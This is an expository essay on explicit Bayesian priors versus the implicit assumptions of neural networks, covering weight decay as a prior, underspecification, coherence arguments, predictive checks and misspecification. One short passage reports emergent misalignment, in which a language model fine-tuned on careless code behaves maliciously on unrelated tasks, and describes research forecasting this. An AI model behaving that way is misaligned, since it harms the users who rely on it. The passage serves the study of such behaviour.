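# Explicit Assumptions in Bayesian Statistics, Implicit Assumptions in Deep Learning, and Bayesian Explanations of Neural Networks

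## What a Bayesian model states and what a neural network leaves unstated

In Bayesian statistics, the analyst first writes down how probable each candidate explanation is, then revises those probabilities by a fixed rule as data arrive. Deep learning is the training of neural networks, which are large functions whose settings a computer adjusts until their outputs match a collection of examples. Both methods use observed cases to draw conclusions about new ones, which is impossible without assumptions. A Bayesian analyst states these assumptions as formulas, whereas those of a neural network are implicit in its design, data and training procedure, and nobody has a full list of them. Since the early 1990s researchers have tried to describe neural networks in Bayesian terms, partly in the hope of identifying these implicit assumptions. But "Bayesian" now covers several quite different claims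 about networks, and it is not obvious that any of them helps anyone predict how a network will behave once it is in use.

### One part, twenty tests

Suppose a manufacturer tests a part 20 times and it passes every time. The observed failure rate is zero, but hardly anyone would accept zero as the probability that the part fails the next test. *Bayesian Statistics* (Botts, 2024), a guide for reliability engineers, gives this situation as a reason to use Bayesian methods, because many modern systems never fail in testing and classical statistics then has trouble estimating their probability of failure.

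Write θ for the part's chance of failing any one test. Each possible value of θ is a hypothesis. The prior, p(θ), is the probability the analyst gives to each hypothesis before seeing the data. The likelihood, p(D | θ), is the probability that a hypothesis gives to the observed data D. Here, if the tests are independent and θ never changes, the likelihood of 20 passes is (1 − θ)²⁰. Bayes' rule combines the two:

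$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{p(D)}$$

The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis given the data. Since p(D) is the same for every θ and only makes the probabilities add up to one, the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood.

Analysts often choose a beta prior for pass/fail data. Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to θ^(a−1)(1 − θ)^(b−1) and an average of a/(a + b). Multiplying the density by (1 − θ)²⁰ adds 20 to b. One analyst might claim to know nothing about the part and use the flat prior Beta(1,1), which makes every failure rate from 0 to 1 equally probable. Another, who has handled many such parts, might use Beta(1,99), which has an average of 1 in 100. After the 20 passes, their posteriors are Beta(1,21) and Beta(1,119).

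To predict the next test, each analyst averages over all values of θ, weighting each by its posterior probability. The result is the posterior predictive:

$$P(\text{next test fails} \mid D) = \int \theta \, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta = \frac{a}{a+b+20}$$

With the flat prior this is 1/22, and with Beta(1,99) it is 1/120. The data and likelihood are the same, so the whole gap comes from b, which is 98 larger in the second prior. In effect, the second analyst has credited the part with 98 passes before testing began, and a colleague who doubts the 1/120 knows to ask for the records behind those passes.

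Costa (2025), in *From Hume to Jaynes*, traces the flat-prior answer to Laplace, who used it to calculate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. After n successes in a row, the chance of another is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Costa points out that under a flat prior, no run of successes, however long, makes it at all probable that failure is impossible, because the prior puts zero probability on that single point. In 1939 Harold Jeffreys proposed putting half the prior probability there. For the part above, his prior gives a probability of 21/22 that it can never fail and only 1/484 that it fails next time. Working engineers also use different priors. Botts lists those from three reliability studies; applied to this part, they would give failure chances of roughly 1 in 24, 1 in 35 and 1 in 96 after 20 passes. The studies concerned different systems, so it is reasonable that their priors differ,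 but with so little data the result depends mostly on the prior.

The likelihood also contains assumptions. It treats the 21st test as a repeat of the first 20, so if the part wears out with use, no fixed θ is correct. Statisticians call this misspecification, meaning that no hypothesis in the model is true. Bayes' rule still returns a probability in this case.

### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The input is a list of numbers that passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function to the sums. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) uses the example of telling cats from dogs. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels amounts to 30,000 numbers, which the network has to turn into a label.

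1. The engineers fix the architecture (the number, size and wiring of the layers) and give the weights random starting values.
2. They choose a loss, a formula that scores how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. Lower is better.
3. The computer draws a small random batch of examples, works out how the loss L on that batch changes with each weight w, and moves w a small step in the direction that lowers the loss: w ← w − ε ∂L/∂w, where ε sets the size of the step. Then it draws another batch and repeats. This is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD.
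4. The engineers count the network's errors on held-out examples that took no part in training. A network that had merely memorised its examples would do badly here.

In practice, engineers hold out two sets of data, because an engineer who picks the best of fifty designs by their test scores has in a sense fitted the design to the test data. MNIST, a standard teaching collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, is a typical example. *A Brief Tour of Deep Learning from a Statistical Perspective* (Nalisnick, Smyth and Tran, 2023) gives its usual split as 50,000 images for training, 10,000 for choosing among designs and 10,000 for the final test.

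Nobody has to write down a prior to train a neural network. In *Transgressing the boundaries*, Hartmann and Richter (2023) see this as the main difference from statistics, where the analyst settles the model's assumptions before drawing any inference. Deep learning leaves much of the choice of assumptions to the algorithm.

### Weight decay and the missing average

The loss still contains half of Bayes' rule, the likelihood. A network that classifies pictures assigns a probability to each label, and its usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the right label. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the total loss over all examples is minus the logarithm of the likelihood, which is the probability that the network assigns to the whole set of correct labels. Squared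 error, the usual loss when the output is a quantity, also corresponds to a likelihood. If the true value y equals the network's output f(x) plus Gaussian noise of variance σ², the negative log-likelihood of one example is (y − f(x))²/(2σ²) plus a constant. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wilson, 2020) sets out both correspondences. An engineer who minimizes squared error therefore chooses the same weights as a statistician who maximizes the likelihood under Gaussian noise of constant variance, whether or not the engineer considered that assumption.

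A prior comes in with a common addition to the loss. To discourage extreme weights, engineers often add λ times the sum of the squared weights, a technique with the name weight decay. Minimising L(w) + λ‖w‖² is the same as maximising

$$e^{-L(w)} \times e^{-\lambda \lVert w \rVert^2}$$

When L is the negative log-likelihood summed over the examples, the left factor is the likelihood. The right factor has the shape of a Gaussian prior centred on zero with variance 1/(2λ), since a Gaussian with variance s² is proportional to e^(−w²/2s²). The weights that minimise the penalised loss are therefore the most probable weights under the posterior, known as the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate.

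The translation from λ to a prior variance depends on whether the loss is summed or averaged over the N training examples. Software usually averages it, and the derivation in *Debiasing Mini-Batch Quadratics for Applications in Deep Learning* (2024) implies that the variance is then 1/(2Nλ). With λ = 0.01, the prior standard deviation for each weight is about 7 if the loss is summed, but about 0.03 if it is averaged over 50,000 examples. With an averaged loss and a fixed λ, the implied prior therefore narrows as the training set grows, whereas there is no reason for a genuine prior belief to depend on the amount of data.

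This correspondence does not make the network Bayesian, even when the arithmetic is right. Wilson calls MAP estimation "not at all Bayesian", since it uses only one setting of the weights. In the example of the 20 tests, both posteriors, Beta(1,21) and Beta(1,119), peak at θ = 0. An analyst who kept only the most probable value would predict, under either prior, that the part will never fail, and the 98 credited passes would not affect the prediction. The location of the peak also depends on the scale the analyst uses. If the analyst with the flat prior works with the log-odds of failure instead of the probability, the same beliefs give a density that peaks at a failure probability of 1/22 instead of 0.

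For a network, the posterior predictive is an average over every setting of the weights:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

Ordinary training replaces the integral with the prediction of one setting of the weights. This does little harm when the posterior is narrow, but Wilson argues that in deep networks it is usually broad, so many settings fit the data well but disagree about new inputs. Keeping only one setting loses that disagreement. The random starting weights do not make up for the missing average. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), a textbook, distinguishes the starting distribution from the prior: maximum-likelihood training has only a starting distribution, MAP training has both, and full Bayesian inference needs only the prior.

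### Rules that fit equally well

A neural network's assumptions go beyond weight decay. With weight decay switched off and no other assumptions, the prior over the weights would be flat, and every perfect fit to the training data would be equally good. But training tends to find fits that work on new data, even though other perfect fits fail. Inductive bias is the general term for whatever makes a learner prefer one hypothesis to another that fits the data equally well. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) traces the idea to Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" beyond agreement with the training examples, and proved that a learner without such a basis can do no better than memorise.

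Flexibility does not explain deep learning's success. A large enough network can approximate practically any function, but *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that a histogram can too, and histograms have not had the same success. Some of a network's inductive bias is deliberate, such as weight decay or a layer built to treat a cat the same way wherever it appears in the picture. The rest comes from such things as the choice of data and the behavior of SGD, and researchers have to measure it after the fact. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) aims to do this.

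Hanada gives an example in which the training set has a few white dogs and no white cats. One network classifies by shape. Another does the same, except that it calls anything white a dog. Both label every training picture correctly, and both pass a held-out test drawn from the same collection, which has no white cats either. But if a user uploads a white cat, the first network calls it a cat and the second calls it a dog. Hanada expects weight decay to help, because the colour rule improves the loss on only a handful of pictures, which may not offset the penalty on the extra weight it needs. That is plausible, but it assumes that the colour rule incurs the larger penalty. If the network can compute colour more easily than shape, weight decay could favour the colour rule instead.

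Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs in training and those in deployment. The standard theory excludes it, because the expected loss that a held-out test estimates is, in Hartmann and Richter's definition, an average over a data distribution that does not change after training. The statistician Andrew Gelman argues in *Bayesian statistics and machine learning* that machine learning makes one big assumption, that the training data resemble the test data or that the model can capture the differences. When this assumption fails, several networks that behave differently can do equally well on the training data and tests, a condition researchers call underspecification. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) demonstrates this directly with a method for training sets of models that score alike on familiar data but behave differently on unfamiliar data. It concludes that familiar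 data alone are not a reliable guide for choosing among them.

### Four claims under one name

The claim that neural networks are Bayesian can mean at least four things, which differ in what counts as a hypothesis, where the prior comes from and what the data are.

| Claim | Hypotheses | Prior | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer gives the network an explicit prior | Settings of the weights | A distribution the engineer writes down | The training set |
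| Ordinary training resembles Bayesian inference | Functions the network can compute | How often random weights produce each function | The training set |
| A trained model infers from its input | Possible sources of the text in the prompt | The mix of sources in the training data | The prompt |
| Fine-tuning teaches by giving evidence | Characters or habits the model could adopt | Whatever earlier training made likely | The fine-tuning examples |

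A network with an explicit prior is Bayesian by construction, at least in intention. In practice, however, individual weights have no clear meaning, as Nalisnick and colleagues remark, so it is hard to say what a sensible prior over them would be, and averaging over the weights takes a great deal of computation.

The idea that training resembles inference concerns networks that nobody gave a prior, and it could be false. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, discusses a version by Mingard and colleagues from 2025. They sampled the weights of a small network at random, found that the resulting functions were strongly biased towards simple ones, and proposed that this bias acts as the prior. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) identifies the same basic strategy in several Bayesian accounts, which hold that the network can represent a vast range of functions and that an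 implicit bias towards simplicity determines which it learns. Sterkenburg thinks finding such a bias can only be a starting point, because it doesn't establish which kinds of data the bias is appropriate for.

Inference from the input happens after training, with the weights frozen. For example, a network might be trained on the test histories of thousands of parts whose failure rates follow Beta(1,99). Given a new history of 20 passes, the network with the lowest possible loss would predict a failure probability of 1/120, even if Bayes' rule appears nowhere in its code. Language models' adaptation to examples in a prompt, which researchers call in-context learning, can be interpreted the same way.

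The account of fine-tuning is the loosest of the four. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a language model on careless computer code, and the model then behaves carelessly or maliciously on other tasks. The developer may explain that the code was evidence about what sort of character the model should play. This explanation resembles Bayesian reasoning but usually includes no numbers.

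Evidence for one of these claims does not support the others. For example, SGD might be nothing like Bayesian inference and still produce a model that processes its prompts exactly according to Bayes' rule.

To be useful, a Bayesian description of a neural network should predict how the network will behave on inputs unlike the training data, since the held-out test already gives a good and easy forecast for familiar inputs. The prediction should be as testable as those of the two analysts. Among 1,320 parts that have each passed 20 tests, about 60 should fail the next one if their failure rates follow the flat prior, and about 11 should fail if the rates follow Beta(1,99). Anyone can write down both figures beforehand, run the tests and see which analyst was wrong. The prediction has to come before the result is known because of an old complaint that Sterkenburg recalls, that any conclusion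 can be reconstructed afterwards as the outcome of some Bayesian inference. For example, someone who waits for the network to label the white cat can say that its prior favoured colour if the label is "dog", or shape if the label is "cat", without having predicted either label.

By this standard the whole field is weak, whether or not it uses Bayesian methods. Training shapes a model's behaviour fairly reliably on familiar inputs, according to *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026), but behaviour on other inputs has repeatedly surprised researchers, who forecast it using rules of thumb from earlier experiments. One surprise was emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated matters. This, at least, seems possible to forecast. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that, in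 all twelve settings tested, the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be less misaligned the further a prompt lay from the fine-tuning examples in the original model's internal representations. Researchers can measure that distance before fine-tuning, without a prior or posterior, and a Bayesian account of emergent misalignment would have to forecast it better than the distance does.

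## The case for writing assumptions down

Both analysts of the 20 tests stated their priors, so a colleague could see exactly where they disagreed. For many statisticians, that is reason enough to write a prior down. Some of the best-known Bayesians, including the physicist Edwin Jaynes and the statisticians Leonard Savage and Dennis Lindley, went further. They held that probability is the only consistent way to reason about uncertainty, so anyone who departs from its rules is making a mistake.

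### What coherence demands

Bruinsma, Foong and Turner (2021), in *What Keeps a Bayesian Awake At Night?*, set out the theorems behind this claim and where each can be disputed. Jaynes preferred the one by Richard Cox, another physicist. Cox listed properties that any sensible system for grading plausibility should have. The most important is coherence, which requires different ways of working out the same inference to give the same result. Someone who hears about the 20 passes one at a time should reach the same opinion as someone who hears about them all at once. Cox concluded that any system with all the listed properties is equivalent to probability theory.

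One of those properties is that a single real number measures each plausibility. This requires a person to find one of any two statements more plausible than the other, or to find them equally plausible. Bruinsma and colleagues ask whether this is a reasonable demand on somebody who has no opinion yet about either. The textbook proof also has a gap. Joseph Halpern found a counterexample in 1999, and ruling it out takes a technical assumption that is much less intuitive than the others.

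Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued from betting instead. Suppose an engineer will pay 10 pence for a ticket worth £1 if the part fails its next test, and 95 pence for a ticket worth £1 if it passes. A bookmaker who sells the engineer both tickets takes £1.05 and pays out £1 whatever happens. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book, and the engineer can avoid one only by setting prices that obey the rules of probability. The argument depends on the engineer being willing to buy or sell at the same price. An engineer who would buy the failure ticket at 5 pence but sell it only at 15, and who prices the other ticket to match, is also safe but has no single probability of failure.

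The Dutch book argument also covers only prices set at one moment, so it doesn't show how they should change when evidence arrives. David Lewis extended it by having the bettor announce in advance how each possible result will change the prices. If the announced rule differs from Bayes' rule, a bookmaker can again guarantee a profit. But the argument works only if the evidence makes the bettor certain of a definite statement, and Brian Skyrms has described kinds of learning that don't meet this condition.

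Savage showed that if a person can rank all the available decisions, and the ranking satisfies Savage's axioms, then the person acts as if maximising expected value under one set of probabilities. The axioms imply that an outcome is worth the same in whatever circumstances it occurs. Without this premise, the same choices fit more than one set of probabilities. The premise is doubtful for health insurance, because money may be worth more or less to a sick person than to a healthy one. Savage wrote that his theory "ought not, therefore, be taken too literally", since it describes ideally consistent behaviour.

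Another of de Finetti's theorems bears more directly on whether to write a prior down. Suppose an analyst thinks the order of passes and failures doesn't matter, however long the testing continues. As Bruinsma and colleagues explain, the analyst's predictions are then exactly those of someone who has a prior over a fixed failure rate θ and treats the tests as independent given θ. If this analyst refuses to state a prior, they have one anyway, and stating it only lets other people see it. Abraham Wald proved a related result about decision rules. De Finetti's theorem assumes that the analyst's predictions are probabilities.

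All these theorems leave the choice of prior open. Beta(1,1) and Beta(1,99) are both coherent, and so is a prior that makes the part almost certain to fail. The theorems also concern exact posteriors, which analysts can rarely compute. The physicist David MacKay thought that even a crude approximation to the posterior must improve on keeping a single best setting, but Bruinsma and colleagues doubt that it always does. Variational inference, a popular approximation, replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution and often understates the uncertainty. Because the theorems don't cover such approximations, Bruinsma and colleagues call the standard justifications "practically meaningless", although they find it reassuring that such different starting points all lead to the same rules.

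### What a written model lets people check

The practical case doesn't depend on these theorems. Once a model is written down, an analyst can run a prior predictive check before anyone has collected real data. A computer draws parameter values from the prior, uses them to draw a simulated dataset from the likelihood, and repeats this many times. The analyst then judges whether data like these could plausibly occur.

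*Bayesian workflow* (Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the check produces a surprising result. The model predicts a yes-or-no outcome from several yes-or-no traits. The log-odds of "yes" is the sum of the coefficients for the traits present, and each coefficient has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each prior is mild on its own. The researchers simulated 1,000 datasets of 100 cases each and calculated the share of "yes" outcomes in each dataset. With two traits, the shares were spread widely between 0 and 1. With fifteen, they clustered near 0 and 1, so nearly all the outcomes in a dataset were usually the same.

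This happens because the sum of k independent coefficients, each with a standard deviation of 1, has a standard deviation of √k. For a case with both of two traits, that is 1.4, which as log-odds corresponds to a probability of 0.80. For a case with all fifteen traits, it is 3.9, which corresponds to 0.98. Nobody wrote down the belief that outcomes are nearly unanimous, but it follows from the fifteen modest statements taken together. A few seconds of simulation reveal it while it is still easy to fix.

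Simulated data also help analysts draw on the knowledge of experts, who usually find measurable quantities easier to judge than parameters they cannot observe. *PriorWeaver* (2025) describes a tool that lets analysts express a prior by building an example dataset. Analysts can choose how much knowledge to put into the prior. *Advantages and Disadvantages of Bayesian Learning* notes that, at the extreme, a prior can put all its probability on one detailed model of the world, which amounts to ordinary engineering. The recipe of "think harder" about the prior and "compute harder" on the posterior should therefore eventually work, which cannot be said of many other learning methods.

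After fitting the model, the analyst can run a posterior predictive check:

1. Draw parameter values from the posterior.
2. Use them to simulate a new dataset y^rep of the same size and shape as the real one, y.
3. Compute some summary T of both, such as the largest value or the gap between two groups.
4. Repeat, and see how often T(y^rep) is greater than T(y).

If the real data almost always lie outside the range of a model's simulations, the model is missing something. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (Gelman and Shalizi, 2010) describes how Gelman's team modelled voting by income in American politics. The team first allowed some states to be more Republican than others but assumed that income had the same effect everywhere. Graphs of the survey averages against the fitted curves showed that this was wrong, so the team let the effect vary, without ever calculating the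 probability that either model was true. They then found a much wider gap between rich and poor voters in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut.

Sensitivity analysis means changing an assumption and checking whether the conclusion changes. This can be as simple as rerunning the calculation with two or three alternative models. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, also describes formal versions, which consider a family of small departures from the model, but notes that formal analyses of the likelihood are rare. The analyst who used Beta(1,99) for the 20 tests could do the simple kind in a minute by trying Beta(1,9), which raises the failure probability from 1/120 to 1/30.

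### Ten thousand readings with the same fault

The value of these checks, and a limit on them, shows up in a very small problem. A laboratory scale weighs an object with a true mass of 10 grams. Each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 gram, but somebody set the scale up badly and every reading is also 0.5 grams too high. The analyst doesn't know this. The analyst's model is that each reading equals the mass m plus an independent error:

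$$y_i = m + e_i, \qquad e_i \sim N(0, 1)$$

With a flat prior on m, the posterior is a Gaussian centred on the average reading, with standard deviation 1/√n. After 100 readings, the average will be close to 10.5 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the true value is about five standard deviations away. After 10,000 readings, the standard deviation is 0.01 and the true value is about fifty standard deviations away. The extra readings have made the analyst far more confident of a wrong answer, with the central 95% of the posterior now running from roughly 10.48 to 10.52.

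A more careful analyst adds a term b for a fault that all the readings share. Not knowing its size or direction, this analyst gives it a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5:

$$y_i = m + b + e_i, \qquad b \sim N(0, 0.5^2)$$

The posterior for m has the same centre, but its standard deviation is now √(0.25 + 1/n), which is 0.51 after 100 readings and 0.50 after 10,000. It can never fall below 0.5, because more readings of the same object only give information about the sum of m and b. The central 95% interval runs from about 9.5 to 11.5 and includes the true mass. A hundred readings of a reference object of known mass would reduce the uncertainty about the first object to about 0.1, and we can use the model to calculate this before taking them.

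A posterior predictive check would not have caught the first analyst's mistake, because datasets simulated from the first model have an average of about 10.5 and a spread of 1, like the real readings. A held-out test would have missed it too, since the model predicts the next reading from the same scale as well as any model could. Sensitivity analysis does catch it, but only if somebody thinks of the shared fault and varies its size. However, the first analyst's formula makes the assumption of independent errors visible, so any colleague who has used a badly calibrated scale can dispute it.

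The standard deviation of the prior on b is also an assumption. If it were 0.05 instead of 0.5, the second analyst's estimate would be about ten standard deviations from the truth after 10,000 readings. Jewson points out that in models with a fixed number of parameters, the prior's influence fades as data accumulate, but more data usually doesn't correct a wrong likelihood. The second model represents part of the likelihood's error with b, which has a prior, and that prior's influence never fades either because the data cannot separate m from b.

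### Consequences nobody intended

Fifteen coefficients were enough to produce a prior that the people who chose it would not have endorsed. The problem is more serious in a much larger hypothesis space, where it can affect even priors that look neutral. Suppose the same part is tested 21 times. An analyst who wants to assume nothing might give equal probability to each of the 2,097,152 possible sequences of passes and failures. After 20 passes, only two sequences remain, one ending in a pass and the other in a failure. They are equally probable, so the probability that the last test fails is 1/2, as it would be after any other 20 results. A flat prior on the failure rate gives 1/22 instead. By treating all sequences as equally probable, the analyst has unintentionally written down the belief that past results carry no information about future ones.

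*On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma*, an online dialogue between Adrià, who defends frequentism, and Daniel, who is friendlier to the Bayesian view, takes the objection further. Frequentism here means studying how well a procedure performs, given that someone could run it, without requiring its beliefs to be probabilities. A commenter who sides with Adrià considers a learner that has to discover an unknown function from numbers to numbers. There are far too many such functions to list, so the prior has to come from a formula, and any formula makes some functions much more probable than others in ways its author never reviewed. Most of the possible functions get so little probability that no realistic amount of data would make them probable. If the formula is a randomly weighted neural network, every choice about its size and weights changes the prior again, and practitioners make these choices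 by seeing what works. The commenter argues that it is then hard to say whose beliefs the prior represents.

Daniel concedes that understanding a Bayesian reasoner requires understanding the set of events it assigns probabilities to, which could be "weird and inscrutable". Daniel still regards Bayesian reasoning as the best available to someone with unlimited computation, and wants to keep as much of its benefit as possible with less computation. Adrià disagrees even about the ideal case, because some states of belief may not be probability distributions.

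The objection is right that someone can write a formula down without knowing what it implies. Bruinsma and colleagues cite a result by Persi Diaconis and David Freedman that in problems with many dimensions, arbitrary details of the prior really matter. They find it unsettling that Bayesians can choose any prior they like yet must choose exactly the right one. Prior predictive checks are a partial answer, because they reveal only the consequences that somebody thinks to plot, such as the share of "yes" outcomes. A model with fifteen coefficients has few enough behaviours that a person can check most of them, but for a function with thousands of inputs, a plot covers very little of what the prior implies.

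Radford Neal, who did early work on Bayesian neural networks, replies in the same discussion. He does not expect the first prior to be right. The analyst states a model and prior, gathers data, computes the posterior and checks whether the result makes sense. If it doesn't, either the prior failed to capture the analyst's beliefs or the computation was inadequate, and the analyst learns something by finding out which. This defends explicit priors well as long as someone can recognise a senseless result, which is easier for a weight or a failure rate than for a function nobody can picture. *Toward a principled Bayesian workflow in cognitive science* (2019) adds that prior knowledge can be interpreted only in the context of the likelihood, so reading the prior on its own may mislead even a careful critic.

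### When every hypothesis is wrong

The scale example is a mild case of misspecification, because the wrong model still described the readings correctly. Usually no hypothesis does even that. Gelman and Shalizi describe what Bayes' rule then does. For a large number of observations n, and under some technical conditions,

$$p(\theta \mid y_1, \dots, y_n) \approx p(\theta)\, e^{-n\,(d(\theta) - d^*)}$$

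apart from a constant. Here d(θ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence per observation, which measures how much log-probability hypothesis θ loses on average compared with the true distribution of the data, and d* is the smallest such loss in the model. A hypothesis that is worse than the best one by just 0.01 per observation falls behind by a factor of about 22,000 after 1,000 observations. The posterior therefore settles on whichever wrong hypothesis is closest to the truth in this sense. If two are equally close, it may switch between them forever.

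A posterior can strongly favour one hypothesis over another that is equally wrong. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, imagine an analyst who considers only two hypotheses, that a coin lands heads 20% of the time or 80% of the time, and gives them equal prior probability. The coin is fair, so both are equally wrong. Every head multiplies the odds in favour of 80% by four, and every tail divides them by four. If 100 tosses give 55 heads and 45 tails, the odds for 80% are 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. A fair coin will give a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time.

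Their main experiments show a worse problem, in which the posterior gives little weight to a good hypothesis in the model. In the simplest version, the computer tosses a coin for each data point. On heads, it draws x at random between −1 and 1 and sets y to noise centred on zero. On tails, it sets both x and y to exactly zero. The best curve through such data is the flat line y = 0. The analyst's model includes this line, along with polynomials of degree up to 50, and gives the simple options substantial prior probability. Its only false assumption is that the noise is equally large everywhere. After 100 points, the posterior favoured wiggly curves that predicted badly, even though the points at zero lie exactly on the right line and should have made the problem easier.

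In a larger version with 50 candidate inputs, only four of which mattered, the standard posterior again did badly and recovered only at very large sample sizes. With 100 candidates, it needed even more data to recover. When Grünwald and van Ommen generated data whose noise matched the assumption, the same method worked very well in both cases.

Averaging, which Bayesians normally count as an advantage, is part of the cause. The real noise is zero at one point and larger elsewhere, which no single curve with constant noise can reproduce. An average over many wiggly curves that roughly agree at that point and disagree elsewhere comes closer. The posterior predictive therefore has a better log-probability score than the best hypothesis in the model, but its central prediction has a larger squared error. The larger error doesn't matter to an analyst who cares only about the log score.

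Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose their setup "evilly", and they leave open how often real data behave this way. Several non-Bayesian ways of choosing a model, including forms of cross-validation, also had severe problems on the same data, so the result is weak evidence against Bayesian methods in particular. But it refutes the idea that Bayes' rule always finds the nearest available approximation within a reasonable time.

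Their remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power η before multiplying by the prior. Setting η = 1 gives Bayes' rule, and at η = 0 the data have no influence. The result is often called a tempered posterior. They choose η by checking how well each value would have predicted every data point from the earlier ones, and in the polynomial example a value of about 0.4 restored good predictions. A standard Bayesian method for estimating η failed when they tried it. Bruinsma and colleagues object that the coherence arguments no longer support a tempered posterior and that the meaning of its likelihood is unclear. Jewson reports a different justification, which treats the posterior as the best compromise between fitting the data and staying close to the prior, and does not require any hypothesis to be true.

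Tempering does not correct for the faulty scale. It leaves the posterior centred on 10.5 and changes its standard deviation to 1/√(ηn). To keep the standard deviation at 0.5, the analyst would need η = 0.04 for 100 readings and η = 0.0004 for 10,000. The analyst could not work out these values from the readings, and could add the missing term to the model only after suspecting that the readings share a fault.

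### Models to check and replace

A hypothesis that nobody has thought of has no prior probability, and no amount of data can give it any posterior probability. Lindley advised keeping a little probability for everything that is not logically impossible, which he called Cromwell's rule. The rule works for hypotheses that one can list, but Gelman and Shalizi reply that however many specifications they think of, there are always others they have not thought of. Adding "none of the above" to the list doesn't solve this, because the analyst would have to say how probable the data are under an unknown theory, and the answer could change the whole posterior.

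In their account, therefore, a scientist makes assumptions, states them clearly, works out what they imply and compares this with the data. They reject the picture in which a scientist starts with every possible theory and updates the probability of each. The scientist uses Bayes' rule to work out the implications of a model, but not to decide whether to abandon it. That decision doesn't require a replacement. Physicists knew from the orbit of Mercury and other anomalies that something was wrong with Newtonian physics before they had relativity or quantum mechanics. Even Jaynes, who insisted on treating probability as logic, thought that scientists may learn most when a model fails to fit.

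On this view, the prior is one more assumption to test. Gelman and Shalizi point out that most statisticians are sure their models are false, so their actual degree of belief in the whole set of hypotheses is zero. The prior instead keeps estimates from reacting too strongly to accidents in the data, much as weight decay does in a network. But a statistician who discards a model after looking at a graph is not following Bayes' rule, so the Dutch book argument and Cox's theorem no longer justify the procedure. The case for writing assumptions down then rests on how well the checks work. *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) notes that Gelman himself regards the philosophy as underdeveloped.

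*Bayesian workflow for disease transmission modeling in Stan* (2020) reduces the practice to a loop of building, fitting and criticising a model. Gelman and colleagues go through this loop several times with golf putting. A standard logistic curve fitted professional golfers' success rates at different distances rather poorly. They replaced it with a simple geometric model, in which a putt goes in if its angle is accurate enough for the ball to meet the hole. The only unknown was the typical error in angle, which they estimated at about 1.5 degrees, and the model fitted much better despite having one parameter fewer.

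Several years later, a larger dataset became available, with putts of up to 75 feet. Beyond 20 feet, golfers did worse than the model predicted. The model had left out how hard they hit the ball, so the researchers added a second parameter for control over distance. The new model then ran into computational problems. The new data contained huge numbers of very short putts, and the likelihood treated their success rates as almost exact, which forced the curve to fit them at the expense of the middle distances. As the researchers say, this would have been right if the model were true. They added an independent error term for each distance, so that a large sample no longer forced a nearly perfect fit. The second analyst fixed the model of the scale in the same way.

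But each round of revision uses the data again, and a model revised until it fits may fit only those data. *Visualization in Bayesian workflow* (2017) acknowledges this concern and recommends looking for individual measurements with too much influence and keeping each extension close to the previous model unless the data clearly require a larger change. Checks can also be too easy to pass. Gelman and Shalizi, following the philosopher Deborah Mayo, count a passed check in a model's favour only if the check was severe, meaning that the model would probably have failed it had the model been wrong in the relevant way. Comparing the scale's readings with simulated readings has no severity against a fault that all the readings share. Putts from 60 feet were a severe test of a model fitted to short putts, and the golf researchers could say in advance what success rate the model implied at that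 distance.

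## The case for leaving assumptions implicit and testing the result

The first golf model failed because it predicted a new batch of putts badly. Many people who build neural networks think such tests are enough. They see little need to list the assumptions of a method that keeps predicting new cases well, and they don't think a list would fix one that predicts badly.

### Breiman's two cultures

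Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, made this case to fellow statisticians. In his view, 98% of them began by assuming a formula for how nature turns inputs into outputs, such as a straight line plus noise, and then estimated its parameters. The other 2% treated nature as a black box and looked for any algorithm that predicted well. He thought the majority's approach had kept statisticians away from some of the most interesting problems.

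During Breiman's thirteen years as a consultant, the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to know whether a computer could detect chlorine in a compound from its mass spectrum, a record of the fragments into which the compound breaks. Breiman used 25,000 compounds of known structure to build a decision tree out of 1,500 yes-or-no questions, then tested it on another 5,000. It was right about 95% of the time, both for compounds with chlorine and for those without. The questions drew on a good deal of chemistry, but nobody had to trust that chemistry to accept the test result. Another project was meant to forecast ozone levels in Los Angeles twelve hours ahead. The forecasts gave too many false alarms on two years of held-out data, and Breiman counted the project a failure.

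Breiman also doubted the checks that statisticians run on their models. In a simulation with seven input variables and a known amount of curvature, standard tests did not reject a straight-line model until the curvature was extreme. Such tests have little power unless the analyst specifies in advance what kind of error to look for. The predictive checks of Gelman and colleagues have the same limit.

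Frequentists have long judged an estimator, a rule that turns data into an answer, by how large its errors are across many possible datasets. The calculation is the same whether the rule came from a prior, a hunch or trial and error.

The argument is strongest for pictures and sentences, because nobody knows how to write a usable prior for them. Even for black-and-white pictures of 100 by 100 pixels, there are 2^10,000 possibilities, and a prior for a cat detector has to assign a probability to each way of labelling them all. The golf researchers could derive their formula from geometry, but people can't state the rule they use to recognise cats.

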